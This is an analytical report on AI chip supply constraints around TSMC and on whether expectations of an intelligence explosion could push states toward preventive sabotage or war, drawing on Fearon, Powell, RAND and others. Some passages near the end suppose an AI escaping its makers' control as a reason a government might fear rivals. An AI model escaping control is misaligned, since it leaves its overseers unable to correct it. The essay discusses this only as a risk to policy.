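Stratechery calls TSMC the brake on the AI boom. Cloud companies began spending heavily soon after ChatGPT appeared, but TSMC didn't, and because fabs take years to build, this led to the chip shortage of 2026. Stratechery concedes that TSMC is being "extremely rational" but argues that its caution only moves the risk to the cloud companies, which lose sales when they can't get chips, while TSMC avoids having empty fabs. Those lost sales could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade, though they won't appear in annual reports. Stratechery thinks pleading with TSMC to build more won't help, because TSMC has already declined that risk. It thinks the customers would do better to help Intel or Samsung become a serious rival, so that TSMC would fear losing business if it built too little.

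Chiam and colleagues write that the surge in demand caught TSMC "flat-footed". They point out that the biggest computing build-out in history began in late 2022, yet TSMC's capital spending passed its old peak only in 2025. They expected AI to use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, leaving little for phones and ordinary processors. They also report that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 alone, and think it would have added more with more computing power.

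The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026 partly justifies TSMC's caution about building more capacity. On 15 October, the day TSMC announced a record profit, shares in the memory makers Samsung and SK hynix and the equipment maker Tokyo Electron dropped sharply. 박 attributes the wider sell-off to calls for slower AI development, doubts about how companies would pay for their data centres, and rising interest rates. According to onvista, TSMC's shares fell by up to 3.1% in Frankfurt that day, and investors also feared that income from AI wouldn't grow fast enough to pay for the infrastructure.

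Falling share prices reflect investors' fears about demand, but customers were still raising their forecasts in October. The falls could themselves reduce demand, though, because some buyers of AI chips depend on investors and lenders. The consulting firm Gartner, cited by onvista, warned that projects worth $3.5 trillion were at risk of write-offs. It expected 80% of the smaller firms that specialise in AI data centres to be close to failure or taken over within a few years. If that happened in 2028, when many of TSMC's new fabs are due to open, TSMC's caution would seem justified.

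However, the fall in share prices in 2026 does not justify TSMC's low spending in 2023 and 2024. If TSMC had begun more fabs in those years, they would mostly have been open by the time shares fell, and customers would have bought all their output. The share falls are a much better argument against doubling the 2026 budget than against the critics' complaint about past spending.

The calls for slower AI development can also give a chipmaker who takes the forecasts seriously a reason to build less. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong warns that chipmakers would quickly feel the effects if AI companies slowed the development of new models. A chip executive who becomes convinced that an intelligence explosion is coming in 2028 would expect enormous demand for chips if it goes ahead. But she might also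 expect frightened governments to halt the largest training runs, or to restrict who can buy her chips, as Washington already does with China. In the newsvendor example, her new belief could raise both the chance that demand is 500 and the chance that it is 100. If the chance of 100 stayed above one third, she would build no more than before.

### What firms did when demand proved real

TSMC did respond after it saw customers' results and inspected their data centres. Morningstar (2026) interprets TSMC's July budget increase as a response to the cloud companies' larger budgets for 2027. TSMC has nearly 20 facilities in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. It is adding fabs for its 3-nanometre generation, which has been on sale since 2023, and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. TSMC originally planned to start production at its second Arizona fab in 2028, but Focus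 Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) gives a start date in the third quarter of 2027.

TSMC has kept some freedom to stop building. The extra $100 billion brought its promised investment in Arizona to $265 billion, but when analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market and customers' needs. TSMC has also bought a second large piece of land there. Land and permits cost little compared with machines, and having them ready lets TSMC expand sooner if demand holds up and lose less if it doesn't. In the newsvendor rule, this lowers Co, so a firm would have reason to plan for more capacity even if its beliefs about demand stayed the same.

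TSMC's customers have started looking at other chipmakers, as Stratechery recommended. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time before ...’* (2026) reports that Apple and Nvidia were considering Intel for some of their chips in 2028. Samsung has won orders from Tesla. Wei isn't very worried, because designing a chip for a new supplier's technology and then producing it in volume takes years.

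Elon Musk plans to make chips himself through Terafab, a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. He aims to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, though he admits that the dates are very uncertain. TSMC has discussed using some of Terafab's capacity but insists on operating any fab it uses, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own. Musk would be taking on the risk that TSMC declined, so if he completes Terafab, it will be much stronger evidence of his confidence in AI demand than a request for more wafers. He had not spent most of the money for it by October, when Tesla cut its 2026 capital spending forecast from more than $25 billion to about $20 billion.

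Almost all of this new capacity will arrive too late for the earliest forecasts. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027, companies will have to run the first rounds of the feedback loop mostly on chips from fabs that TSMC had begun building by 2025. To supply more chips for those rounds, a chipmaker would have had to act on the forecasts in 2023 or 2024, when Chang could hardly believe that his customers needed ten fabs.

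## How expecting a rival's breakthrough creates a motive to attack

A government that expects a rival to reach an intelligence explosion first may want to attack while it still can, even if it doesn't think the rival is hostile. It may expect the rival to become strong enough to demand almost anything, and no promise the rival makes beforehand could stop it from doing so. Political scientists developed this argument about armies and nuclear weapons, and it applies to AI only to the extent that leaders believe AI will shift power in the same way.

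### Why states fight when both could gain from a deal

War is destructive, so two states would usually do better to agree on the likely outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and any split between $31–$69 and $69–$31 is better for both. To explain a war, we have to know what kept the two sides from agreeing on one of those splits, as well as what each had to gain by fighting.

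The first of two explanations Fearon finds convincing is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to bluff. If both are sure they would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can give both that much. AI could make disagreements about who would win more common, because it is easier to count a rival's missiles than to measure what its models can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its systems.

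The other explanation is the commitment problem. Two states can agree about who would win and understand each other's aims, and still fail to make a deal because nobody can enforce it. If one state will be much stronger next year, it will have a reason to break this year's bargain, and the other knows this. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that both problems, and especially this one, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence.

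Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. For example, a prime minister might be certain that a neighbour with superintelligence would never send troops, but still expect it to dictate her country's borders, its trade terms and what her country's AI companies may build. Evidence that the neighbour has peaceful intentions would reassure her only a little, since peaceful governments also push for terms that favour them.

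### Why a large and fast shift in power is worse

Suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would destroy a fifth of that value, and each state now has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can therefore expect 40 a year from fighting today, or 400 over the decade, compared with 500 from an even split.

Now suppose that next year one of them will make a breakthrough in AI that raises its chance of winning a war to 95%. The other state could then expect only 4 a year from fighting, so the stronger one could keep the peace by offering it 4 a year. Even if the rising state gave up this year's entire 100 to avoid an attack, the declining state would get only 136 over the decade, far less than the 400 it can expect from attacking now. Both states would prefer ten years of even shares to a war, but the rising state can't commit to giving 50 a year once 4 is enough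 to prevent one.

If the same change takes nine years, with the rising state's chance of winning going up by five percentage points a year, the two states can avoid war. The rising state can give the declining state 76 in the first year, 68 in the second, and so on down to 4 in the last. These payments add up to 400, which is what the declining state could get by fighting, and the rising state keeps 600. The rising state also has a reason to keep paying, because the declining state could still attack at each stage. A rapid takeoff leaves no time to compensate the declining state in instalments.

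Fearon's version of the argument has a formula. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning before the shift and p₂ its chance afterwards. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A bigger shift increases the left side, and a costlier war increases the right side. For a very patient state, with δ close to 1, the right side is close to zero because a single payment matters little compared with an endless future.

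Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are dividing. He finds that bargaining breaks down when the gain in what the rising state could secure by force, from one period to the next, is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. For patient states this simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the total, a sudden jump of more than 25 percentage points leads to an attack. If war destroys half or more, no jump is large enough, and that is one reason nuclear weapons matter so much to this argument.

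Powell shows that bargaining over a source of military strength can fail in the same way. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says one of its main reasons was that it feared he would use the advantage to demand more. A state that hands over advanced chips is likewise weaker in the next negotiation. But Powell also reports Fearon's earlier result that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession causes a jump in power, as a shipment of chips might if it were enough to start an intelligence explosion.

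Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem, and it can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became more certain of what Hitler wanted. If inspectors confirmed that a rival was three months from superintelligence, they would clear up any misunderstanding about who was ahead, but they might also convince a hesitant government that it had to attack at once.

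### Why promises may not help

The rising state could promise restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They think this is difficult if everyone is certain that only the United States will get such AI.

A promise is credible only if the government making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gains from dominating every other country could be enormous. The United States could pledge a trillion dollars as a guarantee, but if AI then multiplied its economy, losing that money might seem minor. An aggressive government could also make the same promises as a restrained one and break them once it was dominant. In Patell and Guest's model, a government can't prove its good intentions by spending money up front, because an aggressive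 government has even more reason than a restrained one to pay whatever it takes to avoid an attack.

Intentions also change, so even if Chinese leaders trusted the current American president completely, they would have to worry about the next one and about how holding so much power might change either president. Private ownership of the AI might not reassure them either. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

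Fearon mentions a more practical remedy, which is for the rising state to give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too, a practice called compensation. The leader in AI could do something similar by sharing computing power or its model. It would lose much of its advantage but might prefer that to a war.

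### Germany in 1914

Germany's fear of Russia before the First World War is a standard example of this logic. German leaders saw Russia's military power growing. Even if Russia never attacked, they feared it could take a more aggressive line in the Balkans, which they and Austrian leaders thought could break up the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war, but Fearon argues that such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing, because a stronger Russia would have pushed harder whatever it had said in 1914.

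Fearon doesn't think fear of Russia's growth caused the war by itself. The fear made German leaders more willing to gamble in a dispute that had begun for other reasons. They accepted a serious risk that Russia would fight, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped it would back down.

Fear of a rival's AI might lead to war in the same indirect way. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, the chipmaking island that China claims, more likely to turn into war. A Chinese or American leader who would never start a war over a data centre might take bigger risks over Taiwan if she thought her country's position was about to collapse. Historians would probably disagree about whether AI caused such a war.

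### What makes a preventive attack more likely

In their RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this literature to AGI. They assume that rapid technical progress continues and ask how it would affect international politics. The working paper and a later version published by RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, both analyse three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

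The study uses four variables, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is high if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage.

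**The expected shift in power.** Each belief in this finding removes a reason to wait. If AI brings growth but little military advantage, a slower country becomes relatively poorer but can still defend itself. If the advantage is military but brief, the country may only have to get through a few dangerous months. Clark adds that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, other states may feel they have time to catch up. The American security practitioners who answered the 2026 survey expected about five years between AGI and superintelligence. A leader who agreed would have less reason to attack than one who expected five months.

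The motive to attack also depends on how well an attack would work. Large data centres are hard to hide and hard to protect. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But bombing a building doesn't destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, or what the researchers know. The RAND study recommends building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI doesn't depend on "a few vulnerable and mission-critical nodes". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict. Greater resilience would weaken the motive to attack without changing anyone's beliefs about takeoff.

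A country that attacks a rival risks retaliation, lost trade and the anger of other countries. Past decisions about nuclear programmes suggest that these risks matter a great deal. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had little ability to hit back. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States also did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons and expected to lose that monopoly. American leaders held back in both cases even though they did not doubt that nuclear weapons worked, so belief in a technology's power is not enough to cause an attack.

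**Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A leader who expects to fight a rival eventually has a reason to do it while her country is strong. The RAND study also counts cases in which she expects the rival to make excessive demands rather than go to war. Whether conflict seems inevitable depends heavily on the relationship between the two countries. Britain would probably not bomb an American data centre even if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence next year.

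Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A government that already has AGI has seen what it can do, and might have new cyberweapons that make an attack easier. One that is trying to stop a rival from building the first AGI has to risk war over a forecast. So if the United States built AGI first, it might be more tempted to attack China's data centres than China had been to attack American ones. If China's leaders expected this, they would have another reason to act early.

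### When an attack would seem worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how these variables fit together. All the numbers are invented. A state values its position at 50, which would fall to 5 if a rival gained a lasting decisive advantage, so it stands to lose 45. Let q be the chance, as its leaders see it, that the rival will gain such an advantage if nobody interferes. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent this, and c the cost of attacking. An attack saves 45 × s × q on average, so it seems worthwhile if

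45sq > c.

| Option | s | c | Worthwhile if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Military strike | 0.5 | 10 | 0.44 |
| Military strike on a nuclear power | 0.5 | 40 | No q is high enough |

Sabotage is the option least likely to work, but it requires the least confidence because its cost is so low. When the cost is 40, a strike with a 50% chance of success isn't worthwhile even if the leader is certain of the danger. A strike that was sure to succeed would be worthwhile only if the leader's confidence, q, were above 0.89.

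The value of q depends on three of the four beliefs that people often treat as one: that takeoff is near, that it would give the rival decisive power, and that the lead would last. The fourth, that the government can change the outcome, is part of s. If a leader gives the first belief a 50% chance, and each of the other two a 50% chance given the ones before it, q is 0.125, which is too low to make either sabotage or a strike worthwhile.

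Suppose a run of alarming results then convinces her that takeoff is near. That raises q to 0.25, which is enough to justify sabotage but not a strike. If she also becomes certain that takeoff would bring decisive power, q rises to 0.5, and a strike on a non-nuclear rival is just worthwhile. Forecasters who persuade a government only that AI will advance very fast may therefore make that government more likely to sabotage a rival, but not willing to go to war.

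Patell and Guest also question whether the rival would use its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. If the leader who is certain about takeoff gives this a 50% chance, q falls from 0.25 back to 0.125, and sabotage is no longer worthwhile. That is why they think reassurance could work in practice even if it can't be complete. But q should probably fall by less than half, because on Fearon's account a rival with no wish to destroy anyone would still use its strength in negotiations.

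Patell and Guest derive a similar threshold, but assume that the rival is certain to become dominant and that an attack is certain to stop it. A state then attacks if the chance that the rival will turn aggressive is greater than the cost of war divided by the loss the state would suffer from that aggression. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 45, the state attacks if that chance is above 22%. A leader who is sure that a rival will soon be able to do whatever it wants may therefore attack even if she has a fairly good opinion of the rival's intentions.

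The calculation uses what leaders believe, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the true chance of a lasting decisive advantage is 5% but a leader believes it is 50%. After subtracting the 10 she loses by striking, she expects an average gain of 1.25, but the true average is a loss of about 8.9. If she instead believes the chance is 5% when it is really 50%, she will do nothing and see no reason to regret it until it is too late to strike.

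In 2026 most leaders probably put q well below these thresholds. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it, which may make preventive war less likely. They think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China's spies are good enough to follow American progress closely, so its leaders might notice an American intelligence explosion soon after Americans do. But it observes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt is a problem for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance,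 because leaders who don't expect a rival's AI to threaten them have little reason to sabotage it.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that a successful attack solves the problem permanently, but many attacks would only cause a delay. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Iraq kept working towards a bomb in secret. If the state's 50 is spread over ten years at 5 a year, and a rival's dominance would reduce this to 0.5 a year, then an attack that delays the rival by two years saves 9 instead of 45. Neither the strike nor sabotage would then be worthwhile, even for a leader who is certain of the danger, because the strike would save 4.5 on average but lose 10, and sabotage would save 1.8 but lose 2.

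A short delay could still be worth the full 45 if it let the attacker overtake its rival. In a rapid takeoff, a state two months behind might need only a two-month delay to get there first. A state two years behind would gain much less from the same attack, unless it could repeat the attack many times. Sabotage is therefore more tempting in a close race than in one with a clear leader, at least for a state that wants to win.

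A state can also wait and attack later. The leader who puts q at 0.25 would lose about 4.4 on average by striking now. But if she will learn for certain whether the danger is real while she can still act, she can wait and strike only if it is. A strike would then be worth 12.5, and because the chance of this is one in four, waiting is worth about 3.1. Sabotage is also worth more if she waits until she knows, at 1.75 compared with 0.25 now. So a government that does nothing in 2026 may still intend to attack at the first clear sign of an intelligence explosion.

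Waiting only works if a later attack could still succeed. If the rival uses its improving AI to defend its networks and moves its work into hardened sites, the attack's chance of success might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The attack would then prevent an expected loss of only 9 and cause a loss of 10, even if leaders were certain of the danger. This gives leaders a reason to act on weaker evidence than they would like. It also gives the rival a reason to hide the start of an intelligence explosion until its defences are ready, and a government that knows this will be less reassured when it sees nothing unusual.

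A government might also fear that the rival's AI would escape its makers' control. The breakthrough would then be a disaster even if the rival gained no advantage, and q would depend on both the chance of takeoff and the chance of losing control. But the government would have just as much reason to fear its own AI programme and everyone else's. Attacking one rival would help very little if a third country, or the attacker itself, built the same system six months later.

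Powell describes a separate reason for war, which is that permanently deterring a rival may cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If keeping up in an AI race costs the state an extra 1 a year for ten years, and a successful strike would end the race, then a strike with an even chance of success saves another 5 on average. The q needed to justify the strike falls from 0.44 to 0.22. An expensive race could therefore make war more attractive even if nobody's forecast of takeoff had changed.

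Finally, the calculation assumes that a state has a single set of interests. Powell shows that a faction in power may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country as a whole, if winning the war would make the faction more likely to stay in office. A president who had promised voters that the country would win the AI race might find it easier to order an attack than to admit that a rival was about to win.

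## Why a government that expects rapid takeoff might still not attack

Fearon's 1995 paper explains why a state might attack a rising rival, but he doesn't think a nuclear-armed state would have good reason to attack over a rival's AGI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons would still protect such a state from invasion, and from coercion over anything vital, however good its rival's AI became. If he is right, a nuclear-armed government could expect superintelligence within a year and still have little reason to start a war over it. But his argument doesn't cover countries without nuclear weapons, and leaders who don't believe it might still attack.

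### Fearon's case

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power was its ally. Now North Korea can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they haven't helped it stop Kim Jong Un's nuclear programme.

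The weaker country needs a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing a first strike. If both sides have one, Fearon writes, a conflict becomes less like a wrestling match and more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gave Russia as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over the issues that matter most to Russia.

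To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched, or stop them from reaching their targets.

Destroying a rival's nuclear weapons means finding every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden stockpile at the same time. Submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and the newest ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would lose. Fearon adds that nobody can rehearse such an attack. An AI could simulate it thousands of times, but with no real cases to check the simulations against, its estimate of the chance of success might be badly wrong.

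A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much confidence an attacker would need. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of mounting the strike. The strike is worthwhile only if πV is greater than (1 − π)D + I, which is the same as

π > (D + I) / (D + V).

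If an attacker values success at 100, the harm from carrying out the strike at 10 and the harm from retaliation after a failed strike at 1,000, it has to be about 92% sure of success for the strike to be worthwhile. If it puts the harm from retaliation at 10,000, it has to be more than 99% sure. An attacker with 100 targets and a 99% chance of destroying each one has only a 37% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent. To reach 92% overall, it would need a chance of about 99.9% on every target.

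Even if hacking a rival's command network is easier than finding its submarines, it would disable the network only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate these networks from other computers more strictly than they do now.

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random and travel with decoys. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a nuclear state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities ahead of time, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to hit its airfields. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that steers itself over long distances.

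Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify panic, an all-out arms race or a preemptive attack. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

If he is right, the motive for preventive war is weaker. There is a lower chance, q in the earlier threshold example, that a rival's AI would bring a lasting decisive advantage. A war between nuclear powers would also destroy much of what they were fighting over, and in Powell's model no jump in power leads to an attack if war destroys at least half of it.

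### Capabilities that might prove him wrong

Fearon dismisses some objections as "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, someone suggests that AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system. When he answers that the country can disconnect it, the next suggestion is that AGI could brainwash the officers. He admits he has no answer to that, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among anyone's most pressing problems. If AGI can do anything that physics allows, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, since nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

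He prefers to ask what AGI could not do. It could not break the laws of physics, foresee which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in a private room, or predict the outcome of a war that depends on countless small events.

Rendall and colleagues, writing mainly about the danger of losing control of AI, reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. People speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

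This is a good reason not to put the chance at zero, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do. If a leader gives a 5% chance to a disarming weapon that nobody has imagined, that is still far below the 22% needed to justify even covert sabotage in the threshold example. She would need evidence that the weapon was likely, and she can't have any for a weapon nobody has thought of.

Pimpale (2026) raises a more specific objection in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks disarming strikes have been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s by doing most of the engineering and paperwork. A state with a large AI lead could then afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of orbital interceptors to stop any missiles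 that survived.

Pimpale illustrates this with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million, which makes defence too expensive to be worthwhile. He says building interceptors would become rational if they cost $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same. A much richer attacker might still win at equal prices, but only by spending a great deal.

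Pimpale's figures from two rocket companies also suggest that even the tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Research, development and administration account for roughly half to 70% of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and manufacturing. He expects some savings there, and thinks military products have more paperwork to cut. Even if costs fell far enough, a rival would probably see the satellites and interceptors being deployed, and these defenses could not stop a bomb already hidden in a city.

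Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon, because much of his argument depends on countermeasures. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the United States' 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had first deployed. A navy that replaces its submarines every few decades could not keep up. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, thinks deterrence will probably hold but concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

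Some countermeasures are much quicker than building a new submarine. A navy can play recordings of its submarines through underwater speakers to confuse an enemy's sensors, and an army can scatter decoy launchers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being tracked in the ocean could keep them in large lakes such as Lake Superior. The Cold War is also mildly reassuring. At times from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, many of which had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The United States still never attempted a disarming strike, which would have had to destroy the Soviet Union's land-based missiles and bombers too.

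Fearon is therefore probably right about a takeoff that lasts several years. For one that lasts months, his conclusion depends on whether the weaker state already has enough well-hidden weapons when the takeoff starts.

### What a nuclear state could still lose

Nuclear threats work only when the stakes are high enough to make them believable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that America's arsenal didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the United States' survival. It argues that a state with AGI could win proxy wars without attacking other nuclear powers' territory. If China won the race to AGI, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

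Fearon accepts much of this. He says the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize "marginal territory", and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, and people there might not consider their territory marginal.

These losses could still give a state a motive to attack, though a much weaker one. In the threshold example, the state would lose 45 if a rival became dominant. If the state's own nuclear weapons limited that loss to 15, sabotage would be worthwhile only if q were above 0.67, and a military strike would never be worthwhile, even against a country that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons.

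Nuclear weapons also give little protection against an AI that escapes its makers' control, since it may have no cities to threaten. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. A government that wanted to attack mainly because it feared a rival's AI would escape could accept his whole argument about deterrence and still want to attack.

### Turning AGI into power

A state that built AGI would not immediately gain power over other countries, even those without nuclear weapons. CNAS argues that it would have to use the technology to gain wealth, military strength and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. The AI would have to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives.

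If an AGI designs a much better swarm of drones, somebody still has to build factories, find suppliers, test the drones and train soldiers to use them. Fearon points out that each step involves many decisions by people and agencies that want different things. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb it to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

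The enemy will also adapt. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) notes that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jammers and netting. Modern battles destroy so much equipment that an army with AGI would need constant new supplies, so its factories would limit what it could do. Winning battles may not be enough either. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the governments it wanted.

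These delays slow the shift in power, which leaves more room for a bargain. But they would also give a declining state time to attack after it learned that its rival had AGI and before the rival's new weapons were ready. A leader who expected to lose everything once those weapons were ready might see this period as her last chance.

The delay would be shortest for cyberweapons, which need no factories, so a state could use a new hacking tool on the day its AI wrote it. Weisiger considers cyberweapons the most plausible way for AGI to outperform people in war, though he doubts they could leave an enemy defenceless. An intelligence explosion might also speed up manufacturing, since AI could design the machines and plan production. CNAS and Weisiger give good reasons to expect delays, but not to expect them to last as long as they did in the past.

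### When leaders believe something else

The defence analyst Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter in the volume edited by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for deterrence than how soon it arrives or what it can do. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s. But a leader who thinks it will arrive next year and make her country's missiles useless may act on those beliefs even if she is wrong about both.

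Such a leader might attack a rival's data centres while her own deterrent still worked. The leader of the country that was ahead could make the opposite mistake and attempt a disarming strike because her AI had supposedly found every enemy weapon. Lalwani doubts an American president would accept such a finding without question. Fearon also thinks a planned strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack first.

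*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much the decision to attack depends on the starting belief. It assumes that AGI under its builder's control brings absolute domination, so the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting then does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and deterrence fails. The same model gives very cautious results for a nuclear standoff, where it assumes the other side can retaliate. A leader who began with the paper's assumption about AGI and one who began with Fearon's could both reason correctly and reach opposite decisions. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" is closer to the paper's assumption, if he meant it.

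Both sides need to accept Fearon's argument. China's leaders might be confident that their missiles would survive, but think that the Americans believed otherwise. They would then fear an American strike that would fail to destroy the missiles but still kill a great many people. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that an enemy can locate one's weapons might undermine deterrence.

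Frightened states might also protect their weapons in ways that make an accidental war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that these states could let more officers order a launch, in case AI-guided drones killed the president, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to take such risks with AI.

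The essay also describes two ways beliefs about a technology can be wrong. Early on there is often a "hype period", when people think the technology works better than it does, and this could lead to a war over a capability that didn't exist. Later there may be a "trust gap", when it works better than people think, and this could prevent a strike that would have succeeded.

Mueller advises the US government not to oversell AGI's military potential while the United States leads the race and its rival feels insecure. He concedes that the government's statements have little influence compared with those of companies that attract investment by overselling it.

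### Whether uncertainty restrains or provokes

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disagree about which part of the race is most dangerous. Kreps fears the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals intend or what their rivals' AI can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She prefers fast progress that other governments can follow, such as through published test results and data on computing power. She also hopes that AGI could calm crises by predicting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

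Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, while the nuclear powers needed years of diplomacy to reach a fairly stable one. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons respond to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before any human understands what is happening. He argues that competition already makes companies less careful. Some used to hold back a new model for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks.

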